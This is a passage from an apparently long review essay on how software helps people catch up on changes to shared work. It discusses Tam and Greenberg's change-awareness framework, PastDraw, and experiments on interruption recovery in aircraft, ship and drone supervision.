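Animation seems to have helped people track where the sentence had gone, while colour helped them see whether it had changed. When the sentence stayed in the same place, all four displays were about equally fast. Adding animation to colour made people faster overall, though not significantly faster when the sentence moved a long way, and it made almost no difference to accuracy. Fourteen of the 16 participants liked the combination best.

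The error rates were very low, but somebody who always answered "no change" would have been wrong just 11% of the time, because the sentence changed in only 8 of every 72 comparisons. Chevalier and colleagues don't separate missed changes from false alarms. If all the errors with the best display were missed changes, people missed about one change in seven.

The task was also easier than catching up usually is. The participants knew which sentence to watch, and the experimenters used only changes that affected at least 5% of its characters, which would probably exclude Ben's new travel figure. Scrolling was switched off, and participants did not have to explain what a change meant. The coloured display without animation resembles the marks in a word processor, so the experiment gives those marks some support. Chevalier and colleagues expected people to use the animation to find an interesting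 moment in the history, and then a static comparison to study it. They did not test animation as an alternative to side-by-side comparison.

### How the TeamWave users managed

TeamWave Workplace, the system of virtual rooms, gave returning users very little help of this kind. In *A Comparison of Usage Evaluation and Inspection Methods for Assessing Groupware Usability*, Steves, Morse and colleagues followed five researchers who used it for two and a half months to plan robotic welding experiments at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The system logged 7,620 events, and the five researchers filled in questionnaires and gave interviews. Two or more people were present for only about a quarter of the time the system was in use, so most of the work depended on people noticing what others had left.

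Early in the study, the researchers devised a scheme for notifying one another by email of changes to a room. The difficulty of detecting changes without these emails ranked sixth in severity among the ten most obvious problems. The five ranked above it all concerned communication, such as following several conversations in one chat window.

Tam and Greenberg's later description of it as the "major usability problem" is therefore stronger than the original finding. They also call the evaluators independent, although Greenberg co-wrote the evaluation. The emails, however, may have made the problem look milder than it was. Tam and Greenberg describe a reluctance to leave urgent material in rooms, but the welding researchers kept using TeamWave to the end, seemed generally satisfied with it, and liked having their notes and documents in one place.

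The email scheme resembled the separate reports that Dourish and Bellotti had argued against nine years earlier. The group presumably accepted the extra work because the rooms showed so little. Unlike marks in the workspace, though, emails reach people who haven't opened it. The sender also decides when the message arrives, which helps with anything urgent.

### When opening a file counts as reading it

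Software can send such notices automatically. Wikipedia users could put a page on a watch list and receive an email when somebody changed it. A "recent changes" page listed the latest edits across the site, and Viégas and colleagues describe it as an important way to follow activity since one's last visit. They suggest that watch lists may explain why people repaired vandalism so fast. Some frequent users said they looked for unfamiliar names in these lists to decide quickly which edits to read.

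A list of recent edits doesn't show each reader which ones are new to her. Each row in a Wikipedia page history linked to a comparison with the version just before it. After five new edits, a user could read five comparisons, or try to remember which version she had last read and compare that with the current one. Diffamation can animate everything since a chosen revision, but the reader still has to choose the right one.

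To tell a reader what is new to her, a program has to store a baseline for each reader. The simplest baseline is a record of the latest version she has opened of each document. When a newer version appears, the program puts an unread mark beside the document's name. If it has kept the old versions, it can also compare the current one with the version in her record and show her the changes. When she opens the document, the program updates the record and clears the mark.

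Unread marks can be wrong because opening a document is poor evidence of having read it. Suppose Carla adds a spending rule on page six of the grant budget. Ana then opens the budget on her phone to look up an address on the first page, and closes it without seeing the rule. The program now treats the rule as seen, so on Monday it shows no unread mark and reports no changes since her last visit. This is arguably worse than having no marks, because the absence of a mark gives Ana a reason not to check. The opposite mistake can also happen. If Ben reads a printed copy, the program keeps marking the changes as unread, and he may learn to ignore the mark.

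The program could limit the damage by keeping a list of Ana's visits, not just the latest, so that she could go back to an earlier baseline. It could also record which passages were on her screen and for how long, as read wear does. That record would have shown that she hadn't read page six. But people can look straight at a changed passage without noticing the change, as the experiments on change blindness showed, so time on screen is only a rough guide to what she has noticed.

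Another option is to move the baseline only when the reader does something deliberate. In *Enabling Truly Collaborative Writing on a Computer*, Hainsworth (2006) built and tested a prototype in which writers control when other people's changes enter their own copy, while the computer tracks the changes they have not yet merged. A glance at the first page then needn't count as reading the whole document. But the reader has to decide when to merge, and someone in a hurry could merge twenty changes at once without looking at any of them.

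## A framework for what returning collaborators ask, 2002 to 2006

A program could record many facts for people who return to shared work, including the version Ana last opened and the passages that have been on her screen. For drawings in particular, nobody had worked out which facts a program should show. James Tam, a student of Greenberg's at the University of Calgary, ran into this problem while building PastDraw, a drawing program that tracked its users' changes and displayed them in several ways. When the first version was nearly finished, he felt something was wrong with how it presented changes but could not say what. He put the program aside and listed what a returning collaborator may need to know.

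Tam set out this list as a framework in *Change Awareness in 2D Graphical Workspaces* (2002) and used it to identify PastDraw's flaws. Tam and Greenberg presented the framework in *A Framework for Asynchronous Change Awareness in Collaboratively-Constructed Documents* (2004) and included the critique of PastDraw in a longer paper in 2006.

### Four displays and nine people

Before PastDraw, Tam tested four ways of showing changes. *Change Awareness in Software Engineering*, by Tam, McCaffrey and colleagues, describes the test. Nine students and professional programmers looked at class diagrams, which show a program's structure with a box for each part (a "class") and lines for the connections. The participants had to imagine that they had been away from a project and wanted to know what their teammates had changed.

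Every version marked changed boxes in red, with a darker red for more changes. The four versions differed in how they displayed the details. Each person tried all four in random order, with different changes each time. They answered questions about the changes and rated each display from 1 to 5.

| Display | How it showed the details | People who liked it best | People who missed a move or couldn't explain it |
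|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Text below the diagram giving the change, its author and the time | 5 | 7 |
| Labels | ADD, DEL, MOD or MOV beside the changed item, with faint outlines of earlier positions | 2 | 5 |
| Storyboard | A small picture of the whole diagram after each change | 1 | 5 |
| Replay | An animation of the changes to one box | 1 | 2 |

The written descriptions were the most popular, with an average rating just over 4, but they were also the worst at conveying moves, because a box's path across a page is hard to describe in words. The participants may not have cared much about these moves, since the position of a box in a class diagram doesn't affect the program. Three of them instead wanted to see when something moved from one part of the program to another.

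This is too little evidence for choosing a display. The four displays differed in content as well as form, since the replay left out who made each change and when. Reading a description took one click, while the storyboard took several. The participants had never seen the diagrams before the changes, so unlike a real colleague, they had no memories to guide them. Tam later wrote that people took longer to absorb the replay and the storyboard but answered more accurately with them, though he gives no times or overall scores.

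The participants' comments about their own work are more useful. Most said they would ask whoever had made the change. Three said it was very important to know why somebody had made it, and one gave the example of a customer who had changed the requirements. So a name beside a change is valuable partly because the reader then knows whom to ask for the reason.

### From live awareness to past events

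The framework builds on Carl Gutwin's 1997 doctoral thesis about groups that work together at the same time. Gutwin listed what members of these groups know about one another: who is present, what they are doing and why, which object they are working on, where they are working and looking, and what they can see and reach. He added a shorter list about the past: who was there and when, where they have been, what they have been doing, when an event happened, and how an object came to be in its present state. He did not develop the second list further because his subject was live work.

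In *Change Management* (March 2000), Tam, Greenberg and Maurer adapted Gutwin's questions for people who return to a diagram. They wanted to tell these people whether anything had changed, how many changes there were, where and how things had changed, who had made the changes, and why. The later framework keeps "has anything changed?" as the opening question, drops "how many?", and adds "what?" and "when?".

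Tam and Greenberg list thirteen kinds of information, which they call elements, under the resulting six questions. They also distinguish three perspectives. A person may want to know about one artefact, one colleague, or all or part of a workspace. The table gives shortened versions of their questions, with Ben as the colleague.

| Question | Elements | About an artefact | About a person | About the workspace |
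|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | Location, gaze and edit history | Where was it when I left, and where is it now? | Where has Ben been, looked and made changes? | Which parts have people visited, looked at and changed? |
| Who? | Presence history, identity, readership and authorship history | Who has looked at it or changed it? | Who has worked with Ben? | Who has been here, looked around or made changes? |
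| What? | Action history | What changes have people made to it? | What has Ben looked at, changed and done? | What has changed here? |
| How? | Process and outcome history | How has it changed? | How has Ben changed things? | How has the workspace changed? |
| When? | Event history | When did it change, and in what order? | When did Ben make his changes? | When did changes happen here? |
| Why? | Cognitive and motivational history | Why did somebody change it? | Why did Ben make that change? | Why did that change happen here? |

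People can start anywhere in this table, and one answer often suggests the next question. In one of Tam and Greenberg's examples, a programmer asks when most of the changes to a system happened and learns that it was while her colleagues were converting it to run on another operating system. She knows there is a methodical way to do this, so she wants to see the steps they took. People can also sometimes infer one answer from another. If the programmer knows who is responsible for each part of the program, she can work out from a change's location who probably made it.

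The "how?" row shows why the elements matter as well as the questions. A designer could consider "how?" answered because a program compares two versions, and forget the process history, where Ana would learn that Ben had raised the travel budget and Carla had changed it back.

### Visits, reading and edits

A location history records which parts of a workspace a person has visited, a gaze history which parts she has looked at, and an edit history which parts she has changed. Only the edit history directly records changes. Tam and Greenberg include the other two because frequently visited parts are good places to look for changes, and because it can matter that somebody has visited a part without editing it. If Ana has sent Carla the budget for approval, the edit history is empty whether Carla has read every page and is satisfied or has not opened the file.

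A readership history, which lists the people who have viewed an artefact, would distinguish the two cases. Tam and Greenberg also suggest that viewing a change without objecting implies acceptance. That seems risky, since the Canmore officials looked at the plan and did not object to a gate they had not noticed.

A readership history can also list everything that one person has seen. A program could use Ana's list as her baseline. Tam and Greenberg discuss readership histories mainly as a way to follow other people, for example to check whether everyone who has to sign off on a document has looked at it.

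### Reasons and impulses

Gutwin's list for live work includes the goal of an action, but his list for the past has no "why?" question. Tam and Greenberg added one and divided its answer into two elements. A cognitive history describes the reasoning behind a change, which they call a "rational reconstruction of the person's goals and plans". A motivational history describes the impulse that actually led the person to make the change at that moment.

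Suppose Ben deletes a paragraph because he is tired of arguing with Carla about it, and an hour later adds a note that he cut it to save space. The reason is sensible, and the shorter document may well be better, but saving space isn't why he deleted the paragraph. If Ana later finds there is room after all and puts the paragraph back, she will restart an argument she didn't know about. Most notes people write about their changes are probably closer to cognitive history, even when they are honest.

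In 2006, Tam and Greenberg expected people would have to write most of the "why?" information themselves. A program can easily record small actions, but it is hard for it to identify which belong together. It could group actions that are close in time or space, but people often switch between jobs and mix their steps. Explaining the purpose of a group of actions would also require technical expertise and knowledge of the team's priorities, habits and goals, many of them unstated. Tam and Greenberg thought that the computers of the time could not sense these things and were not intelligent enough to build a full picture from them.

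A more intelligent program would solve only part of this problem. If a customer asked for a change over the telephone and nobody wrote it down, the reason is in neither the drawing nor its history. A program might guess the reason, but the reader could check the guess only by asking someone.

Relying on authors to explain their changes has disadvantages too. Tam warned that their notes may be incomplete, wrong or missing, and thought that even rudimentary automatic explanations might help. Writing a note may also not be worth the effort for a small change, because the reason is obvious.

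### PastDraw and the missing night

PastDraw combined several of the techniques from the 2000 test. It coloured each changed object by who had last changed it. Short labels marked additions, deletions, moves and other modifications, while faded outlines and arrows showed an object's previous position and size. When the user pointed at an object, a note showed what had been done, by whom and when, along with any comment that person had added. A replay animated the changes, and thumbnails of all the drawings in a project gave an overview. Users could filter the changes by person, kind of object and kind of change. Once users had agreed on a set of changes, they could accept them, and the program stopped displaying them.

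Tam explains PastDraw's weaknesses through an invented couple, James and Jenn, who are designing their dream house. One morning, a week after they last accepted changes, James finds a note from Jenn, who was up most of the night with new ideas. He opens PastDraw to see what she did.

He hides his own changes and starts the replay. It starts with changes from a week ago, and he cannot skip to last night or filter by date. It includes all of Jenn's false starts and small adjustments, and each change disappears from the screen after a moment. When he filters out moves and modifications, too much is missing for him to follow what she was doing.

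James then turns on the labels, which show that Jenn has deleted his pool table from the living room. He finds that she has added a pool table to the drawing of the upper floor, with a comment explaining that the room will be a recreation room. He has to work out that the table has moved, because PastDraw, like a diff program, shows the move as a deletion and an addition.

Tam then checked whether PastDraw recorded each of the thirteen elements. He judged that it recorded edit history and event history properly, ten others partly, and motivational history not at all. Some of the gaps were serious. PastDraw did not record changes to text, so if Jenn had relabelled the nursery as an office, James would have seen no sign of it. It also stored nothing about people who looked at a drawing without changing it.

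A separate check of the displays gave worse results.

| Display | Shows fully | Shows partly |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Where | Who |
| Labels | Where, what | – |
| Outlines and arrows | – | Where, what, outcome |
| Replay | – | Where, what, process, order of events |
| Pop-up notes | What | Who, when, why |
| Project overview | Where | Who |

None of the displays fully showed who made a change, when, how or why. To learn who moved the television, when, and where it had stood before, James would have to look at its colour, point at it to read the note, and follow an arrow back to a faded outline, then repeat this for every other object. Tam and Greenberg pointed out that the marks also made it hard to picture the drawing before the changes. The displays mostly described single objects, so James could find out what had happened to each piece of furniture without seeing that Jenn had rearranged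 the house around a recreation room. Tam and Greenberg concluded that their "grab-bag" of techniques did not give a comprehensive understanding of the changes.

The example of James and Jenn also shows the limits of the checklist. PastDraw passed the check on recording event history because it stored the exact time of every change, but James still could not see what Jenn had done the night before. Tam found this problem by imagining a person with a task. A designer who only ticked off elements could easily have missed it.

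Tam's redesign, presented as a mock-up, is built around a storyboard. The picture on the far left shows the drawing when the viewer last opened it, and the one on the far right shows it now. The pictures in between show it each time somebody opened or closed the file. A slider adds more pictures, up to one for every change, and the viewer can play an animation of what happened between two of them. James would see the overall result first and could then look more closely at last night's changes. Before opening the program, he would see a small notice on his desktop that something had changed. The design fits the framework well, but the storyboard had been one of the least popular displays in the 2000 test, and Tam left testing the new version to later work.

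### A checklist without priorities

The framework's main strength is that it helps designers notice missing information, such as whether a colleague read the drawing without changing it, which is much harder than criticising a label already on the screen. But there is little evidence that the framework helps. Tam and Greenberg derived it from Gutwin's theory and their experience with PastDraw, then used it to criticise the same program, whose builder already knew that something was wrong with it. The test with nine people doesn't support the framework, because it took place before the framework existed and helped to shape it. Tam and Greenberg acknowledge that the framework "is not formally validated".

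Tam and Greenberg also don't rank the questions, because the importance of each depends on the person, the task and the setting. This is reasonable, but it leaves designers with the hardest decision, which is what to show. They say that showing all thirteen elements at once would probably overwhelm people, and advise designers to rely on a deep knowledge of the users and their work.

Their choices for PastDraw show how easily such judgements can go wrong. They decided that the program didn't need direct records of who had looked at which objects, reasoning that the combination of objects in a drawing usually matters more than any single one. That may be true of furniture in a dream house, but their paper opens with a plan in which a single object, the gate, mattered a great deal.

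Tam and Greenberg also mention that the framework does not cover conflicting changes by different people, the handoff of responsibility for a change from one person to another, or changes that seem trivial to their author but important to a reviewer.

The framework also omits how a change affects the reader's own work. In *Change Management*, Tam and colleagues noted that they were concerned with what had changed, whereas software engineers usually study how a change will affect the rest of a project. The framework inherited that limit. Ana could have answers to all six questions about Carla's new spending rule and still not realise that it makes her conference trip too expensive. She needs to know this before she can decide what to do, which is the last task in catching up.

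Tam and Greenberg proposed that several research groups build tools that follow the framework and observe people using them at length. Researchers still cite the framework. *Exploring Bichronous Collaboration in Virtual Environments* (2025), for example, cites the 2006 paper, but a citation is not evidence that the framework helps anyone catch up. Such evidence would require an experiment that compares people returning to changed work with a tool based on the framework and people using an ordinary tool, and counts the changes each group finds and misses.

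## Catching up after an interruption in supervising machines, 2003 to 2018

Researchers have counted the changes people find and miss, but in a different kind of work. Between 2003 and 2018, psychologists and engineers tested tools for people who supervise aircraft, drones or ships on a screen and sometimes have to look away. In these experiments, a simulation makes the changes instead of colleagues, and the absences last a minute or two. But like Ana, the participants return to a situation that changed while they were away, and the experimenters know exactly what changed.

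### Resuming a task that did not wait

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is in a situation, how it fits together and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call the process of regaining it situation awareness recovery. A common measure is the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person resuming the task. In *Situation Awareness Recovery* (2013), Gartenberg and colleagues report that after an interruption, people scan more objects, spend less time on each, and often return to ones they had looked at before.

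Much of the earlier research on interruptions used tasks that do not change while the person is away, such as programming a video recorder. One influential theory holds that a goal fades from memory when a person sets it aside, and that cues in the surroundings, such as the recorder's half-finished settings, help to bring it back. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, also cite findings that people are very good at resuming a visual search after a short break if the picture is the same, and tend to look first where they left off.

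In a changing situation, the place where a person left off may now be empty or hold something else. She has to remember what she was doing and also work out what has happened since. St. John and Smallman point out that this involves matching old objects with new ones. A radar screen might show five similar symbols before the interruption and six afterwards, all in different positions. The one nearest the ship may be new, or it may be an old one that has turned. After an absence of a few seconds, people can match symbols by their positions, but after a longer one they have to guess. Returning to a document is easier in this respect, because a paragraph that has moved usually still has most of its old words.

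### Fifty aircraft and five displays

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared five displays in a simulated naval task. Thirty-five people, recruited from the public, local universities and the researchers' own company, watched a map with about 50 aircraft on it. They had to report every significant change by clicking on the aircraft and then on the detail that had changed, such as its altitude.

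In about half of the significant changes, an aircraft had crossed one of three rings drawn around the participant's ship. These changes were fairly easy to spot because the aircraft was just inside the ring. Another quarter were new aircraft, and the rest included sudden descents, increases in speed and turns towards the ship. Participants could ignore friendly aircraft and any that were following an air lane.

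Each person worked through three 15-minute scenarios that averaged 36 significant changes each. The map disappeared without warning five times per scenario, and the person rated their mental workload instead. Three of these interruptions lasted 30 seconds and two lasted 120 seconds. One or two changes happened during a short interruption and five or six during a long one.

Each person used only one of the five displays. The times in the table exclude the periods when the map was hidden.

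| Display | What it added to the map | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | 17 seconds to report a change that happened in view, 23 seconds for one during an interruption |
| Plain replay | A button to replay everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | 22 seconds and 32 seconds |
| Replay with markers | The same replay, with a red triangle and a "pop" sound when an aircraft changed | Fewer misses than with plain replay or no aid |
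| Markers alone | A triangle and a pop when an aircraft changed; the triangle stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong reports |
| Change table (CHEX) | A pop and a new row giving the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of the change | No misses and the fewest wrong reports |

CHEX (Change History Explicit) is a table that Smallman had devised a few years earlier. Selecting a row circled the aircraft on the map and showed its details. The rows could be sorted in other ways, but in this experiment they stayed in order of time. People with the table were 57% faster overall than people with no aid. Those with no aid missed 30% of the changes that happened in front of them and up to 48% of those that happened during interruptions, according to St. John and Smallman.

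The triangles helped people find the aircraft that had changed, but not identify the change. The current map showed few clues, so participants often guessed whether, for example, an aircraft had descended or turned.

When St. John and colleagues analysed the easy and difficult changes separately, people were slower with plain replay than with any other display or with no aid at all, and the gaps between displays were wider for the difficult changes. People with plain replay reported only half of the changes that had happened during interruptions. Replaying a two-minute absence took six seconds, during which the live situation kept changing.

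In the Diffamation experiment, by contrast, animation helped people see how a text had changed, but those readers were following one sentence they had picked out beforehand. Here, any of 50 aircraft might have changed, and nearly all of them were moving anyway.

People still pressed the replay button about 30 times in each scenario, with no decline from the first scenario to the last. St. John and colleagues attribute this to "naïve realism", a belief that a lifelike display must be useful. That may be right, but these participants had never tried the other displays, and their only alternative was to search the map unaided.

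Interruptions still slowed people down when they had the change table. Across all the displays, people took 34% longer to report changes that had happened during an interruption. With the table, they took about 10 seconds to report each one, probably because several were waiting at once. St. John and colleagues give a figure of only one second for changes in view. That seems too low for a report that took at least two clicks, and it is hard to reconcile with the overall gain of 57%.

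The biggest reservation about the experiment is that the table nearly gave participants the answers. The experimenters had decided which changes were significant, the software detected exactly those changes, and participants only had to report them. They could have done this from the table while hardly looking at the airspace. The experiment is convincing evidence that people are poor at finding changes themselves and that a replay doesn't help them much. It didn't test how well people do when the table is incomplete or when they have to act on the changes it lists.

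### Four principles, and the trade-off between them

From this experiment and others, St. John and Smallman derived four principles for the design of such tools:

1. Detect changes automatically, because people are so bad at it.
2. Announce them unobtrusively, so that a trivial change doesn't interrupt important work.
3. Give an overview that people can sort, so that they can start with whatever matters most.
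4. Keep clutter off the main display, but make the details easy to call up.

A pop-up message breaks most of these rules. It covers part of the map, interrupts people even when it isn't urgent, and often shows little information until someone clicks on it. Circles around changed aircraft are better, but they don't show a returning person where to begin. In the first test of CHEX, in 2003, people took 29% longer to find critical changes with circles than with the table.

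The principles describe CHEX rather well, since its developers wrote them. But St. John and Smallman also report a simulated mission in which people received messages from their team members, and putting new messages straight onto the map worked better than their usual solution of keeping them in a list until somebody asked for them. St. John and Smallman suggest that returning people may be willing to put up with some clutter because catching up is their main task at that moment. The same clutter gets in the way of somebody who has been watching all along and has other things to do.

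### When noticing changes is one job among four

Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, built a copy of the CHEX table into a simulation of a Canadian frigate's radar. In their first experiment, which had no interruptions, 51 students had to classify each aircraft by how threatening it was, judge how soon a hostile one would reach the ship, and shoot it down. They also had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed harmless turned hostile. Each student worked for about an hour, during which 128 of these changes occurred.

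The students didn't have to report changes. Vallières and colleagues counted a change as missed if a student took no action on the aircraft within 15 seconds. By this measure, students with the table missed 14.9% of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The article also describes the table as worsening detection, a stronger claim than this result supports.

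There is better evidence that the table did harm in other ways. When students had the table, more hostile aircraft hit the ship, and students rated their mental load at 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3 without it. Eye tracking showed that they were also more likely to look at a change and still not act on it. In those cases they had spent an average of about half a second looking at the change's entry in the table. The table seems to have taken up attention without helping much, although students spent only 2.4% of their time looking at it.

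The second experiment tested the same table with 39 other students, whose only job was to press a button whenever an aircraft turned hostile, while the computer classified the aircraft. This time the table clearly helped. Students who had it missed fewer changes, found them sooner, and reported a mental load of 6.0, compared with 7.2 for those without it. They also used it far more than students in the first experiment had, making nearly half of their selections through it.

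So the same table was useful when finding changes was the only task, but a burden when it was one of four tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments measured misses differently. In the first, a student who clicked on a changed aircraft for some other reason got credit for noticing the change. Vallières and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the miss rates look too low. It may also have hidden a real difference between the two groups, in either direction.

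### Arrows for a ship's operator

Neither of those experiments involved an absence. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested the same people with and without an absence. They simulated dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses a vessel's own propellers to hold it in place, for example above an oil well. The operator has little to do until something fails.

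Twenty-two students monitored nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and the vessel's distance from its intended position. After about two minutes an alarm sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach", using rules they could look up. In half of the scenarios, they spent those two minutes on an unrelated attention test and saw the readings again only when the alarm sounded.

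The support was an arrow that appeared beside any reading that rose or fell by more than a set amount within five seconds. The arrow stayed there, and the student still had to decide whether the change mattered.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Time to a correct decision | Mental effort (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 78.6 |
| Interrupted, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67.3 |
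| Not interrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 49.6 |
| Not interrupted, with arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 52.7 |

After an interruption, the arrows raised accuracy from 58% to 78%, roughly the level of people who had been watching throughout. This improvement was statistically significant. Among people who had not been interrupted, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% with the arrows, but that change was not significant. The percentages are rough because each student made only three decisions in each condition.

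van der Kleij and colleagues also conclude that the arrows increased workload when there was no interruption. This rests on a difference of three points on a 150-point scale, and they report no separate test of it. The participants' comments give it some support, since they complained that the arrows were distracting and gave them more to attend to. Still, the experiment is much better evidence that the arrows help after an absence than that they do harm without one.

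The arrows did not restore people's speed. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows helped people find changes but not remember what they had been doing. A simpler explanation may be that people who had watched the readings for two minutes could have a decision nearly ready when the alarm sounded.

These arrows gave more information than the red triangles in the earlier experiment, which marked an aircraft as changed but left people to work out whether its speed, altitude or course was different. An arrow beside the wind strength shows what has changed and in which direction. This may be why people could make good use of such a simple mark.

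### Timelines for people who supervise drones

In their 2006 paper on supervising drones, *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles), Scott, Mercier and colleagues objected that the earlier experiment had not tested replay fairly, because its replay tool didn't highlight any events or let people choose which ones to see. This is only partly right. One of the two replay displays did mark the changed aircraft, but neither let people skip to a particular moment.

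Scott and colleagues' own tool had a timeline with a small icon, or bookmark, for each event, such as a new threat or a drone changing its route. In one version, clicking a bookmark showed the map as it was at that moment. In the other, people could also play an animation of any period at about ten times normal speed.

The students supervised four drones and left the room six times, for about two minutes each time. Some of the decisions they faced on their return depended on what had happened while they were out. In one case, a dangerous area now lay across a drone's route, and the drone could go around it to the north or the south. North was the better choice because the area had been moving south during the interruption. The map showed only the area's current position, so the students also needed to know how it had moved.

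The results are weak, however, because only nine students took part, divided among three versions of the display. Students with either kind of replay could name 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those with no tool. The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they recovered. Scott and colleagues report that the tools led to significantly better decisions in simple situations, but by their own figures the result just missed even the lenient threshold they had set. The tools made no clear difference to decisions in complex situations, like the one with the moving threat.

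Some participants found the timeline cluttered. They relied on bookmarks for threats and targets, which affected their decisions. They used bookmarks for the drones' status only when they had to list every event for the experimenters.

The next version of the tool had a shorter list of events. In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008), participants led a simulated team that used drones to protect a convoy. The timeline showed four kinds of event: attacks on the convoy, lost drones, strikes on enemy targets scheduled too late to protect the convoy, and broken communication links. Of the twelve participants, the half who had the timeline were not significantly faster after one-minute interruptions than the half who did not.

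Sasangohar (2009), in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, then tested the same timeline under harder conditions. The mission was more complicated, and the interruptions lasted two minutes instead of one. During each interruption, participants tried to identify a place on a world map while the experimenter talked to them to keep them distracted. The 24 participants each did the task once with the timeline and once without it. They recovered from an interruption in 9.8 seconds on average with the timeline, compared with 28.0 seconds without it. They also made better decisions with the timeline, in both simple and complex situations.

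This is a large effect, and the participants had a great deal to do besides noticing changes. But Sasangohar had deliberately made the task harder so that the tool would be more useful, after participants in the earlier study had apparently managed by remembering how things stood before they left. Together, the two studies suggest that the timeline helps once an absence is long or distracting enough for people to lose track. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) also reports faster and more accurate recovery with a timeline of this kind, but it probably describes the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

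In a follow-up with 14 people, Sasangohar compared the timeline on a separate tablet with one built into the main map. Most participants preferred it on the map, but its position made no significant difference overall to their speed or decisions.

### Why a list of changes helps some people and hinders others

The conditions in which people used a list of changes help explain why the results on its usefulness look contradictory.

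| Experiment | Away from the screen? | Other jobs? | What the aid showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. John and colleagues, change table | Part of the time | No | Only changes that counted | Much faster, no misses |
| Vallières and colleagues, first experiment | No | Yes | Every change | No fewer misses, more hits on the ship |
| Vallières and colleagues, second experiment | No | No | Every change | Faster, fewer misses |
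| van der Kleij and colleagues | Yes | No | Any large change in a reading | Better decisions |
| van der Kleij and colleagues | No | No | Any large change in a reading | No benefit |
| Sasangohar, first experiment | Yes | Yes | Four kinds of event | Faster, better decisions |

Spare attention is the most obvious explanation for the two results from Vallières and colleagues, since the table was the same and the main difference was the number of other jobs participants had. But other factors must matter too. The uninterrupted students watching the ship's readings had attention to spare and still did not benefit from the arrows, presumably because they had already seen most of what the arrows pointed to. Sasangohar's participants were busy and still benefited a great deal.

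The experiment by Hodgetts and colleagues counts against absence as a general explanation for this, even though people who have been away have more to find out. It used the same frigate simulation, with several jobs at once, but added interruptions. Sixty-two students worked with a table of changes, with a display showing when each aircraft would come close to the ship, or with neither. Both aids lengthened the resumption lag and left the ship less well defended, so a list of changes can slow people down even when they have just missed something.

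The remaining difference is who sorted the changes. In the 2005 experiment, software left out unimportant changes. Sasangohar's timeline showed only four kinds of event, which its designers chose because they were relevant to the commander's decisions. The table on the frigate listed every change, and 25 of the 33 in each scenario were unimportant. One change could also fill several rows. Students had to sort the changes themselves, even when aircraft were approaching and they had little time to spare.

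One possible explanation for this pattern is that an aid helps to the extent that people would otherwise miss things that matter, but reading it takes attention. Absences and difficult displays increase the benefit, while other urgent work and long, unsorted lists increase the burden of reading. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied the sorting while keeping everything else the same.

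Vallières and colleagues suggest ranking the changes by importance, but warn that any automatic ranking will contain mistakes and that people may rely on it too much. A person reading an unsorted list can at least find a change that the designers thought trivial.

### From two minutes to a night away

St. John, Scott, Sasangohar, van der Kleij and their colleagues studied absences of about two minutes at most. People returning to shared work have often been away for hours or days, and it isn't obvious whether the tools would help more or less after these longer absences.

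Lists of changes might well help more after a night away, because people remember less of how things were and would probably find even fewer changes unaided. They are also usually under less pressure. Ana can spend ten minutes on a list of changes to the grant budget without having to watch for threats at the same time, so she is more like the students who had only one job.

But the lists would be much longer. The airspace in the 2005 experiment produced 36 significant changes in 15 minutes. At that rate, a person away for eight hours would come back to a list of more than 1,100 significant changes. A chronological list works well for six changes, but a list of a thousand would need grouping and ranking, which these experiments hardly tested. Designers can also unintentionally tune a tool to short absences. When Sasangohar moved the timeline onto the map, the history it showed shrank from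 ten minutes to two. That was enough for two-minute interruptions but would be of little use after a lunch break.

The definition of a significant change is the hardest thing to carry over to shared plans and documents. St. John and Smallman recommend using simple rules, which they call "trip wires", to pick out the changes worth reporting. This is practical in an airspace, where experts can list the dangerous things an aircraft might do, but people who share a plan or document can change it in ways nobody has listed. A rule that flagged every new barrier across a road would have caught the Canmore gate, but somebody in the planning office would have had to think of that rule before the developers drew the gate.

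## Recovering the reason for a change, 2007 to 2026

The operators in these experiments had to notice that an aircraft had turned towards the ship, but nobody asked them why the pilot had turned. People who return to shared work often need to know why something changed. If Ana knows why Carla cut one of Ana's conference trips, she can decide whether to accept the cut, argue against it or look for another way to pay for the trip. The budget probably doesn't contain the reason, so she has to infer it from the change, find a note or ask Carla.

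### One edit and three tasks

Suppose the grant budget listed "Travel to two conferences" when Ana left and now lists "Travel to one conference". Anyone can easily describe this edit by comparing the two versions.

Classifying the edit's purpose means putting it in a category, such as correcting a mistake or changing the plan. Ana could get this wrong even with a perfect description of the edit. If she thinks "two" was a typing error, she will not realize that Carla has changed the plan.

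Ben correctly sees that the plan has changed and assumes that Carla wanted to save money. But Carla removed the second conference because it takes place after the grant ends, so the funder won't pay for it. When Ben finds cheap flights, he puts the conference back, and the budget now breaks the funder's rules.

The diff is the same whatever Carla's reason was. A note from her would help, but even in an honest one she may give a sensible justification and leave out the impulse behind the edit. Tam and Greenberg call the justification cognitive history and the impulse motivational history.

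### What programmers ask, and whether they find out

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched seventeen developers at Microsoft for about 90 minutes each and sorted the information they looked for into 21 kinds. Six of the seventeen wanted to know why code had been written the way it was. Developers postponed or gave up a larger share of these searches than of any other kind, except searches for the code that caused a particular program state. They were much better at finding out what their colleagues had been doing, which took one minute on average, according to slides by Venolia (2010), *The Next IDE*.

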